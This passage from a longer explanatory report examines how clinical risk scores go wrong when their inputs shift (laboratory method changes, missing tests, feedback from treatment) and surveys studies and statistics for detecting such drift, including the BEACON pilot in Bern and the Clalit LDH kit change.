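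An explanation can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, but not that a relevant input is wrong. In the albumin case, a clinician who checked the explanation against the chart would find low albumin in both and might trust the score more than before.

Other research on explanations has mostly tested whether they help when the model works as intended. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit in 2024, but all the advice in that study was correct. The paper acknowledges that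 agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to accept advice helps when the advice is correct but could do harm when it is wrong.

In a 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the AI's recommended dose in 10 cases but shuffled the reasons given for it, without telling the clinicians. This can help show whether clinicians read the reasons, but 10 cases can give only a first indication. The albumin problem is the reverse, with reasons that look sound and a number that is wrong.

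Many clinicians expect experience to help. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI answers that are wrong but appear confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. This is plausible, but it is an opinion, not a measurement of what junior or senior doctors do. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had a median age of 34, so its results apply mainly to clinicians early in their careers.

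Experience may also help with some errors more than others. A senior doctor has seen more patients and may notice sooner that someone with a score of 60% looks well. But doctors can't learn from bedside experience to tell a true six-month risk of 13% from one of 17%, because each patient either dies or survives, and the outcome is known only months later.

These experiments concern diagnosis, imaging and drug doses, so clinicians may treat a mortality score differently. In British general practice, doctors who record a patient's cardiovascular risk score prescribe statins largely in line with it, while those who record none rely mainly on the cholesterol result. This may be because doctors who follow guidelines are more likely to calculate the score. If the score does influence them, an error like the one that affected QRISK2 could change prescriptions without any alert or list.

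### Does clinical judgement catch a bad score?

Clinicians often don't act on a flag, and those who expect them to filter out bad scores can cite this as evidence that a bad score does only limited damage. In Pennsylvania, clinicians had no documented conversation in more than 86% of high-risk encounters, even with the new system. In New Jersey, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no rapid response call after the notifications began, although some of those patients were already in intensive care or receiving comfort care.

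Clinicians reduce the harm from wrong flags only if they dismiss those more often than right ones. If they skip conversations because the clinic is running late, they will skip them with dying patients too. In the follow-up by Manz and colleagues, 31.4% of the patients who died during the new system's period had a documented conversation, compared with 19.5% under usual care, but more than two-thirds still had none documented.

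The hospitalists' responses allow a rough estimate of how well doctors filter the flags. In the earlier invented example, a new laboratory test raised the number of flagged patients from 96 to 158 per 1,000, and 21 of those 158 die. Suppose the doctors agree with 95% of the flags for patients who die and 83% of those for survivors, a gap in the middle of the range calculated above. They would accept about 134 of the 158 flags. Positive predictive value would rise from 13% to 15%, close to its level before the new test. But the doctors would still act on more patients than the 96 flagged before the test, and would wrongly dismiss the flag for one patient who dies.

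This calculation assumes that clinicians judge the additional flags as they judge others. They might do better if the new flags looked obviously odd, and worse if a busy team stopped reading alerts carefully. The calculation also covers only flags that appear. When a wrongly low score triggers no flag, clinicians have to think of the patient unprompted, as Pennsylvania's did for some of the people who were not on their lists.

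The best evidence for the opposite view, that clinicians tend to follow a wrong score, is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Unlike the studies of real alerts, it was randomised and used cases with known right answers. But its clinicians worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient, ask a nurse or wait for another result. A doctor on the ward can do all of these, and so has more chances to notice a mistake. The clinicians in the experiment also had to give an answer for every case, whereas a doctor with a list of six names can ignore it.

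The two views apply to different errors. Clinicians are well placed to reject a score that contradicts what they can see, such as a very high risk in a young patient with a minor injury, but less so when the score is a few points too high in someone who is old and ill, which is the kind of error a changed laboratory test typically produces. The effect of an error also depends on how the score is used. A rapid response team that arrives after a false alert can examine the patient and leave, losing some time, but a patient who has dropped off a list does not get that check.

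### No study of decisions before and after a real shift

No published study appears to have measured clinicians' decisions before and after a known input shift in a live score. Drift research measures how the predictions changed, and trials of alerts and lists measure what clinicians did while the researchers assumed that the score worked as intended. The closest is a study that counted palliative care visits among flagged veterans, but it did not examine whether the score prompted the visits.

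Pennsylvania's clinics could have provided such a study, because their lists and reminders were in use, they recorded conversations in a standard form, and the score flagged fewer patients from the spring of 2020. But the 40-week follow-up ended on April 20, 2020, just as that decline was starting. The share of encounters flagged fell from about 35% to 28%, or 70 fewer flags per 1,000 encounters. If the chance of a conversation in those encounters fell from the rate for high-risk patients (13.5%) to the rate for others (3.0%), about seven conversations per 1,000 encounters would have been lost. The true number could be quite different, because patients near the threshold are less ill than most flagged patients and the pandemic changed conversations in other ways.

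A laboratory change would make a cleaner test than a pandemic, since it happens on a known date and doesn't change the patients themselves. Laboratories often run the old and new methods on the same samples before they switch. Researchers could use these paired results to estimate each later patient's score under the old method and identify the patients whom the change had moved across the threshold. They could then compare these patients' referrals and conversations with those of similar patients from the months before the switch, whose scores were below the threshold. For patients like the woman with heart failure, they would compare referrals at a score of 17% with referrals among earlier patients who scored 13%.

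## When clinicians' own tests and treatments feed the score

Clinicians produce much of the data behind a risk score. They decide who gets a blood test and who gets treatment, and both decisions end up in the record. The score can therefore change because clinicians test or treat patients differently, including in response to the score itself.

### Why a missing test carries information

Doctors usually order a lactate test because something worries them, such as a drop in the patient's blood pressure, so most patients without a result are ones nobody was worried about. Statisticians call this informative presence, meaning that the existence of a result is evidence about the patient, separate from its value.

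*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in six general wards of a South Korean hospital. Of 6,039 cases, 217 ended in an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. Only 7% of these lacked a lactate result, compared with more than 80% of the others. Almost two-thirds of all cases came from obstetrics and gynaecology, where many patients are fairly healthy, so the gap may be narrower on an ordinary medical ward.

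The team also built two experimental models from vital signs and age. One had an extra yes/no input for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but neither used the test results. AUROC was 0.831 without the extra input and 0.849 with it. The gain is small, perhaps because the vital signs already reflect much of what worries doctors.

In intensive care, *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that indicators of missing test results helped predict death, and helped more for tests that were missing more often. A test that every patient gets can't show which patients worried the doctors. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) noted that several studies recommended adding such indicators to clinical models, but that nobody had evaluated them comprehensively.

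Results can also be missing for reasons unrelated to health. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* points out that patients may get care from several health systems, which leaves gaps in each system's records, and that income and access to care affect how complete a record is. In MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records, patients who died had more test orders than survivors, according to *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*. Female, Black and publicly insured patients had fewer orders than others but a similar variety of tests, so their data were less up to date. This difference may have medical reasons, but if it doesn't, a score that assigns lower risk to patients with fewer tests will underestimate the risk for these groups.

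### How software fills the gap

Many formulas need a number for every input, so the software has to put something in place of a missing result. It can carry the last value forward, treat "no result" as a separate category, or assume a normal value. This choice determines how the score changes when testing habits change.

When the software carries the last value forward, less frequent testing makes the score lag behind the patient's condition. Suppose a patient's albumin falls by 1 gram per litre each month. If her clinic tests her monthly, the value in the score is on average two weeks old and 0.5 grams per litre too high. If it tests her every six months, the value is on average three months old and 3 grams per litre too high. That error is nearly as large as the one the new laboratory method caused for the woman with heart failure, but it makes the score too low. If a patient is recovering,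 the old value keeps the score too high. Once a result is older than the software's time window allows, the software drops it, and the score can jump overnight without any new information.

When a score treats "no result" as its own category, the doctor's decision to order the test becomes an input. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those tested die, as do 16 of the 800 untested. A score using only this input would give tested patients a 20% risk of death and untested patients 2%. If the hospital then added the test to its standard admission order, every patient would get 20%, and the score would predict 200 deaths among the same 1,000 patients, although only 56 would die. A real score also uses the test result and many other inputs, which would reduce the error.

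If the software assumes a normal value when a test is missing, an untested patient looks the same in the data as one whose result was normal. When doctors order fewer tests, fewer abnormal results enter the data and scores fall. This probably contributed to the drop in scores at Pennsylvania's cancer clinics during the pandemic. When doctors order more tests, some patients who were previously assumed to be normal get slightly abnormal results, and their scores rise.

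Sim and colleagues simulated that second change with VC-MAES, a commercial score from 0 to 100 that predicts deterioration up to six hours ahead. (Several of the researchers work for the company that sells it.) VC-MAES carries a patient's last value forward, or assumes a normal value if there is none. The researchers replaced the missing values with random ones close to the average of patients who had been tested, as if doctors had tested everyone. The average score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 for patients without an event and stayed at about 53 for those with one. AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.883. At a sensitivity of 80%, the false alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%.

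The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The untested patients would probably have had better results than the tested ones, so the imitation may exaggerate the rise in their scores. But the researchers also drew the values separately for patients with and without an event, which gave the model information about the outcome that no real hospital could supply.

They also tried multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data. AUROC fell further, to 0.827. They suggest that replacing the assumed normal values erased information about why doctors had not ordered a test. Another possible reason is that the model was trained on data filled in with normal values, in which case any other method would have shifted its inputs.

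### The BEACON pilot in Bern

Noori and colleagues observed the effect of old results during live use of BEACON, an intensive-care warning system in Bern that recalculates each patient's risks every five minutes. Its model for circulatory failure converts 25 clinical variables into almost 600 statistics and feeds them into boosted decision trees. The developers trained it on patients admitted up to 2018. Because the hospital changed its data system in 2024, the team remapped the inputs, tested the models on records from the new data system and ran them silently before clinicians received any alarms.

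The pilot covered 212 patients over about three months, all from the part of a randomised trial in which clinicians received BEACON's alarms. The software logged 223,840 predictions with their inputs, so the team could sort them by the age of the last lactate result. The average predicted risk in the eight hours before circulatory failure fell from 0.18 when that result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old.

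The model may have learned a stronger link between recent testing and risk because of how circulatory failure was defined. The definition requires a lactate above 2 millimoles per litre together with low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation, so a patient without a lactate result cannot clearly meet it. The other data may also have justified some of the fall, because patients who had gone 22 hours without a test probably had steadier vital signs.

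Hyland and others, who developed the circulatory model, had anticipated the problem, but their offline tests underestimated it. They had resampled the test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled moments without a blood pressure or lactate measurement "ambiguous" and excluded them from both training and testing. The last lactate result is likely to be old at those moments. The live software could not skip them, so it had to make predictions in situations that were missing from its training data, which may also have contributed to the low scores.

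Clinicians had little chance of noticing the fault, because a falling score triggers no alarm. They did notice frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Newly admitted patients are often unstable, the software has little data about them, and doctors are already watching them closely.

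The hospital therefore stopped the software from notifying physicians of alarms in the first hour. On these figures, the rule removes about a sixth of the alarms with little downside, although 212 patients are too few to rule out an occasional early alarm that would have helped. The rule does not change how the score is calculated, so untested patients can still have scores that are too low.

BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women than for men (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.87). If doctors in Bern also tested women less often, older results could explain part of the difference. But only 64 of the patients were women, and the pilot can't separate this explanation from others.

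### From an alarm to a test and back to the score

Alarms may also change how often clinicians test. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% after randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients. The team counted only alarms that followed at least eight alarm-free hours. Adjusted for the time since the last test, the hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), meaning that patients who had not yet had their next test got it at an 84% higher rate after an alarm.

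This does not prove that alarms caused the extra tests. BEACON sends an alarm when a patient's data look worse, and a doctor who notices the same deterioration may order a test anyway. Choosing comparison moments from the same patient removes differences between patients, but that patient's condition still changes from hour to hour. A better comparison would use moments when the software calculated an alarm without showing it. The Bern trial alternates between periods with and without alarms, so it could provide such moments if the software keeps running silently while alarms are off.

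If alarms do prompt tests, the score partly affects its own inputs. A new lactate result resets the age of the latest result to zero, which may raise the predicted risk even if the lactate value has not changed. The higher risk can then trigger another alarm and another test. For a patient just below the alarm threshold, no alarm prompts a new test, so her last result grows older and her score may drift down. An input shift that moves a patient slightly across the threshold could therefore have a larger effect than the original error. BEACON's software silences repeated alarms for a period that gets longer for patients who remain at high risk, but that doesn't stop the score from drifting. The pilot did not measure how much the extra tests changed later scores.

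### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Treatment creates another feedback loop. If a high score leads clinicians to give a treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, an analyst who later compares the score with the outcome will count the prediction as a false positive.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its score gives 100 of them a 40% risk of death and the other 900 a 5% risk. At first, clinicians don't see the score. Then they start treating everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, and the treatment prevents half of the deaths in that group. Later, the developers retrain the score on the records from this period.

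| | Silent running | Score in use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high-risk group | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Extra treatment | No | Yes | No |
| Deaths among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

While the score is in use, its positive predictive value drops from 40% to 20% and its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.61, although it identifies the same patients as before and 20 of them survive because of it. After retraining, the score assigns such patients a 20% risk, which is correct only if they get the extra treatment. That risk is below the threshold, so they no longer get the treatment, and 40 die instead of 20. AUROC returns to 0.70, so the retraining would seem successful to someone who judged it by AUROC.

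The rapid response study in New Jersey shows how this could confuse a real evaluation. After the software began notifying the response teams, a smaller share of the patients who scored 60 or more died. Someone monitoring only the score's positive predictive value for death at that threshold would have seen it decline, even if the whole decline came from lives saved.

The loop should be weaker for scores that lead to palliative care, because a conversation about a patient's wishes is not meant to prevent death. It can still affect such a score if another tool in the same hospital prompts treatment that prevents death.

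### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

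The first case is a mortality model that clinicians used and developers then retrained on the resulting records. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining, HealthDay (2023) reports. To still find nine in ten of the patients who died, it would have had to flag more of those who survived. Specificity fell for the reason given in the table. Some patients who arrived severely ill now survived, so the retrained model learned a weaker link between severity and death.

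In another scenario, the hospital first used a model for kidney injury, and developers then built a mortality model. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also saved some severely ill patients. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% specificity, although the hospital had not used a mortality score before. Other scores may thus affect a mortality score built from a hospital's records without its developers knowing.

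The researchers also simulated using the two models at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, even though neither was retrained. If clinicians respond to a kidney warning with treatment, a mortality prediction made at the same moment no longer reflects the patient's risk of death. Eskenazi explains in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that the remedy would be to base each prediction on newly collected data, which can be expensive or impractical.

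Vaid and colleagues concluded that once a model has influenced a patient's care, that patient's records may be unsuitable for training models. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, they advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site and to record when and how predictions influence decisions. An editorial accompanying the study compared the problem to the collapse of language models trained repeatedly on their own output. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, took a milder view, saying that the results did not make predictive models unreliable but showed that they need regular maintenance.

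The simulation shows that the loop can cause large errors, but it doesn't measure their size in practice, which depends on how often clinicians act on a score and how well their treatment works. In real hospitals many flags lead to no recorded action, which would weaken the effect. Retraining can help when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that retraining an emergency triage model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six simulated years. The model ran on past records, so its predictions could not have changed the outcomes it learned from.

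### Estimating what would have happened without the score

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) propose a way to correct for prevented outcomes. They first reproduced the problem with a published model. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, and relabelled some of them as treated. For a share of the relabelled patients who had had a bad outcome, they changed the outcome to a good one. The model's AUROC fell further as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

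Their correction estimates how the score would have performed if clinicians had not responded to it. For positive predictive value, the formula is

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the score on the outcome rate / share flagged)

In the table's example, the score flags 10% of patients, and using it lowers the overall death rate by 2 percentage points, from 8.5% to 6.5%. Dividing 2 points by 10% gives a correction of 20 points. Adding this to the observed positive predictive value of 20% gives 40%, the same as in the silent period. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, needs no correction if the score influences treatment only through its alerts.

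The score's effect on the outcome rate is hard to estimate because a hospital cannot observe what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. In the example, the extra treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points and goes to an additional 10% of patients, which gives the 2-point reduction. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. When the share of treated patients had risen by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%.

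The method requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and in observational data nobody can verify that the analysis has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the score affects care only through an alert. It would therefore not suit BEACON, which makes a prediction every five minutes, or a mortality score that clinicians read in the chart.

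Adding treatment to the model as another input is simpler but may worsen the problem. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a model can learn to associate treatment with high risk. It then predicts higher risk for the patients whose outcomes the treatment has improved.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

The opposite loop arises when clinicians withhold treatment because a score predicts a poor outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would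 have benefited most lose the treatment.

A hypothetical example shows why AUROC would not reveal the harm. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and a model that uses only tumour growth has an AUROC of 0.60. If the patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, only 20 of them survive that long. Twenty more patients have died, but AUROC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

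van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that both loops can mislead an evaluation. If a hospital that had treated nobody begins to treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC means that the policy helped them, and a rise means that it harmed them. The proof covers a simplified case with a single yes/no input, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. An input shift can break that last condition. A hospital whose laboratory or patients changed when it introduced the score could not use the rule to tell benefit from harm.

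They also show that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed any outcomes. This applies only to decisions meant to change the predicted outcome. A six-month mortality score can stay well calibrated and still be useful if it leads to conversations that help patients get the care they want.

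Decisions to stop treatment can also enter a score directly. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* gives the example of an intensive-care mortality model that learns to associate switching off the ventilator with death. Its predictions would be almost perfect but clinically useless, because doctors would already have made the decision the score was supposed to inform.

An input error can start the same loop. The woman with heart failure has a score of 17% only because the laboratory changed its albumin test. If her doctors withheld intensive care because of that score and she died within six months, an evaluation would count the mistaken flag as a correct prediction.

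## How to detect that a score's inputs have changed

A hospital that checks its six-month mortality score only against deaths learns of a changed albumin test half a year late. Checks made early in the path from laboratory to patient care can reveal a fault within a day, but they can't show whether it affects patients. Checks made later in that path take longer but show more of the effect.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* distinguishes leading from lagging indicators for a live model that predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. The leading indicators let the team check the model before the 30 days had passed.

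### Signals that arrive before the outcome

The quickest check is to have software count, every day and for each input, how many patients have no result, how many have only an old one, and how many results arrive in an unexpected unit or outside a plausible range. These counts show a broken mapping table or a switch of units almost at once.

These counts would also have shown the loss of data at Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, where the share of encounters without a preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1% during the pandemic. With about 2,300 encounters a week, chance alone would typically move the weekly share by about 0.8 percentage points, an eighth of that rise. But counts would not show the change to the new albumin method, because every patient still had a recent, plausible result in the usual unit.

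Finding that kind of change requires comparing the values themselves, for example by charting each input's average and spread. It helps to chart new results by blood sample date, separately from the values the score is using, because the new results drop on the day of the switch, while the values in use drop gradually as patients come in for new tests.

Inpatients who have blood taken every day can help to show whether a shift in albumin comes from a change in the laboratory or in the patients, which a chart of albumin alone can't show. Suppose a patient's albumin typically varies by 2 grams per litre from one day to the next, with no overall trend. Among 100 patients tested both the day before and the day after the laboratory change, the average difference would have a random error of 0.2 grams per litre. A drop of 4 would be far too large to be random error, and a change in whom the hospital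 admits could not cause it, because the same patients were tested on both days.

Some shifts come from the patients and disappear without any repair. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that patients' lactate and albumin differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023, and attributes the difference to COVID-19. A hospital that had permanently adjusted its score to the 2021 patients would have introduced a new error for the 2023 patients.

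The distribution of the scores reflects how much each input contributes to them. In the invented hospital where a new test adds 0.3 to every patient's weighted sum z, the average predicted risk rises from 4.5% to 5.8%. The average does not show which input changed, and opposite effects can cancel out, as when a new kidney formula raises some patients' scores and lowers others'. The number of flagged patients is available at the same time and determines staff workload.

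Clinicians' reactions take days or weeks to collect. Complaints can be valuable, and nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts. The share of alerts that clinicians accept is much less informative. If doctors in the invented hospital filter flags as well as estimated earlier, they would accept 84.9% of flags before the new test and 84.6% after it. Nobody would notice that difference, even though the software flags 62 more patients per 1,000 after the new test.

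Clinicians may also ignore alerts that are correct. Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that monitors tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City through a wearable sensor. Clinicians ignored more alerts for the most severely ill patients than for milder cases, even though they more often judged the alerts for the severely ill to reflect the patient's true condition. Perhaps they already knew how ill these patients were. The pilot had only 15 patients, but its results are a reason not to treat a falling response rate as proof that a score has got worse.

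### Outcomes come late and have several explanations

Deaths are the most direct test of a mortality score, but they are a slow and weak signal. If the invented hospital scores 1,000 patients a week, the rise in flags is obvious in the first week. Six months later, 45 of those patients have died, compared with the 58 deaths the score predicted. That gap is only about two standard deviations (one is the typical size of a chance variation), and the fall in positive predictive value from 16% to 13% is about one standard deviation. The hospital would have to combine several weeks of patients to get a convincing result.

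How long a hospital has to wait to measure a score's performance depends on the outcome the score predicts. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged nearly 3 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. The clinic knows the same day whether a patient came, so the researchers could see that AUROC fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. For a score that predicts death within six months, a hospital could not do the same analysis until long after the storm. Patients may also die at home or in another hospital, so their deaths reach the record late or never.

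Even when the outcomes arrive, they aren't enough to determine why a score's performance has changed. A laboratory error that raises scores, a treatment that saves flagged patients and a general fall in the death rate all lead to fewer deaths than predicted. In the veterans' score that Kolla and colleagues studied, positive predictive value fell mostly because fewer veterans had the outcome. An organisation that looked only at outcomes could respond to any of these changes by lowering all predictions, which would be right for some causes and harmful for others.

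*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) adds that the true outcome is often unavailable once a model guides clinical work. For example, if clinicians investigate only flagged patients, they may never learn the others' diagnoses. This is less of a problem when the outcome is death than when it is a diagnosis such as sepsis. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring inputs and predicted risks while outcomes are pending, and periodically rechecking the model on data from new patients.

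### Measuring a shift

Several statistics can turn these signals into alarms, and they disagree about the invented hospital. The simplest is the standardised mean difference, which expresses a change in the average relative to how much patients vary:

SMD = (new mean − old mean) / SD

SD is the standard deviation, usually pooled from both periods. The new test moves z by 0.3, and z has a standard deviation of 1, so the SMD is 0.3. Researchers who compare groups of patients often regard an SMD above 0.1 as noticeable. The SMD misses changes that don't change the average, such as when a less precise analyser spreads the results out.

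The population stability index (PSI) compares whole distributions. An analyst divides the old values into bins, often ten with equal numbers of patients, and counts how many new values fall into each:

PSI = Σ (nᵢ − oᵢ) × ln(nᵢ / oᵢ)

Here oᵢ and nᵢ are the shares of old and new values in bin i. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* uses the customary scale, where 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate change and anything higher is a large one.

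For two bell curves of equal width, PSI cannot exceed the squared SMD, which is 0.09 here. With ten bins, PSI is 0.086. The distribution of scores therefore counts as stable under the customary rule, although the number of flagged patients has risen by almost two-thirds. The rule fails because PSI summarises the whole range of scores, while the flags depend only on the patients near the threshold.

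The input shifts more than the score because the score's other inputs dilute the change. If results of the new test have a standard deviation of 100 units among patients, a rise of 50 units gives an SMD of 0.5 and a PSI of 0.24. An analyst who monitored only the score would therefore miss a shift that would trigger an alarm on the input.

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

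D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

F(x) is the share of patients with a value of x or less. In the example, D is 0.119. With 1,000 patients in each period, any D above about 0.073 is significant at the 1% level, so the test easily detects the shift. With 100 patients in each period, the same D would not be significant even at the 5% level.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 patients in each period, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations would be statistically significant, though it would add only three or four flagged patients per 1,000. A hospital needs to know both how strong the evidence of a change is, which PSI doesn't measure, and whether the change is large enough to matter, which a significance test doesn't show.

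Control charts follow one number over time. For the share of flagged patients, p, among n patients a week, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 patients a week and a normal rate of 96 flags, the limits are 68 and 124. The new test raises the count to 158, which is 6.6 standard deviations above normal.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations that a control chart treats one week at a time:

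Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

In this formula, xₜ is the week's deviation in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that keeps chance variation from accumulating. With k = 0.5, a common choice, the chart gives an alarm when S exceeds 5. A second chart tracks falls in the same way.

| Statistic | Result with the new test | Common alarm level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD of the scores (z) | 0.30 | 0.1 | Yes |
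| PSI of the scores, ten bins | 0.086 | 0.1 | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov D, 1,000 patients per period | 0.119 | 0.073 | Yes |
| Control chart of weekly flags | 6.6 | 3 | Yes |
| CUSUM of weekly flags, first week | 6.1 | 5 | Yes |

The CUSUM chart is faster than the control chart when the effect is small. If only one site, with 15% of the patients, switches to the new test, the hospital has about nine more flags per 1,000 patients, an increase of one standard deviation. The control chart would take about 40 weeks on average to give an alarm, and the CUSUM chart about 10. With no shift, each would give a false alarm only once every seven to nine years.

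That is for one chart, and a hospital that kept weekly control charts for 40 inputs would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. If it instead ran a significance test on each input every week at the 5% level, it would get about two false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

### When the total stays the same

If the software flags the top 10% of patients, a chart of the total number of flags can't reveal a shift in inputs, because the total can't change. When half of the clinics in the earlier example switched to the new test, the flags went from about 500 in each group to 630 in one and 370 in the other. On separate charts for each group, with limits of 436 and 564, both counts would trigger an alarm.

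Charts of flagged patients reveal the shift only when each site is charted separately. The predicted risk at the cut-off is also worth charting. In this example it rises from 9.8% to 11.4%, which shows that something has changed but not where.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues built tools for comparing sites into their software library. These use the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q:

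distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

M is the average of the two distributions. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all values, and measures how far P departs from M. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is about 0.13 between the two groups of clinics in the example. The library also calculates how far each hospital lies from the centre of all the others, so an analyst can find the unusual one without comparing every pair.

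*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital that uses a shared model, and tests this in a simulation. It measures the severity of a shift by the number of monitors that have detected it. Knowing which monitors raised an alarm could also help to find the cause. An alarm at one hospital suggests a local change, such as a new analyser, while simultaneous alarms at every hospital suggest a software update or a new coding rule.

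Overall figures can obscure errors in a small group even when nobody uses a percentile cut-off. In the New York appointment data, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, although the model predicted 31.7%. For morning, afternoon and night appointments, it predicted too many missed visits. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they hardly affected the overall figures. But a hospital cannot simply monitor every small group, because each extra chart adds false alarms and is based on fewer patients.

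### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Noori and colleagues also describe how monitoring found a real change in a laboratory test. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation, uses a gradient-boosted model to estimate chronically ill patients' risk of hospital admission over the next year. Nurses contact patients every six months to two years, depending on that risk. The model was trained on data from 2018 and early 2019. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's most recent result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release.

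In March 2023, Clalit switched centrally to a new LDH testing kit. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the LDH input, and an investigation traced the shift to the kit. Each patient's old result stayed in use until their next test, so the LDH distribution was still moving away from the original 18 months after the switch.

The team estimated the effect by running the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, predicted risk would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues take this as evidence that small shifts can lead to clinically meaningful errors.

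For about 99% of patients, the error was at most 1 point, which would seldom affect a decision about how often a nurse should call. The case study does not report how many Clalit patients would have moved to a different follow-up interval, which would be the best measure of harm. It does show that input monitoring can detect a real laboratory change within months, before anyone tested with the new kit could have complete outcomes for a model that predicts a year ahead.

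An alarm about an input shows only that the input has changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on models that read chest X-rays, distinguishes between changes that are statistically detectable, changes that affect information the model uses, and changes that make the model perform worse. Treating every detectable change as harmful leads to unnecessary alarms, but stable outputs don't prove that the model is safe, because it may still have problems in some groups of patients.

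For a logistic score, the weights help staff judge which alarms matter most. If the invented test had a tenth of its current weight, the same new method would raise z by 0.03 and the number of flagged patients from 96 to about 102 per 1,000. The input's own PSI would still be 0.24, so it would trigger the same alarm. For a tree-based model like Clalit's, staff have to rerun the model with corrected values to learn how much the change matters.

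An alarm that is almost always on is also of little use. In the simulation of hospital admissions from emergency triage, an Australian team tested a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 on patients from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The model's performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, but the PSI alarm would not have singled out those years.

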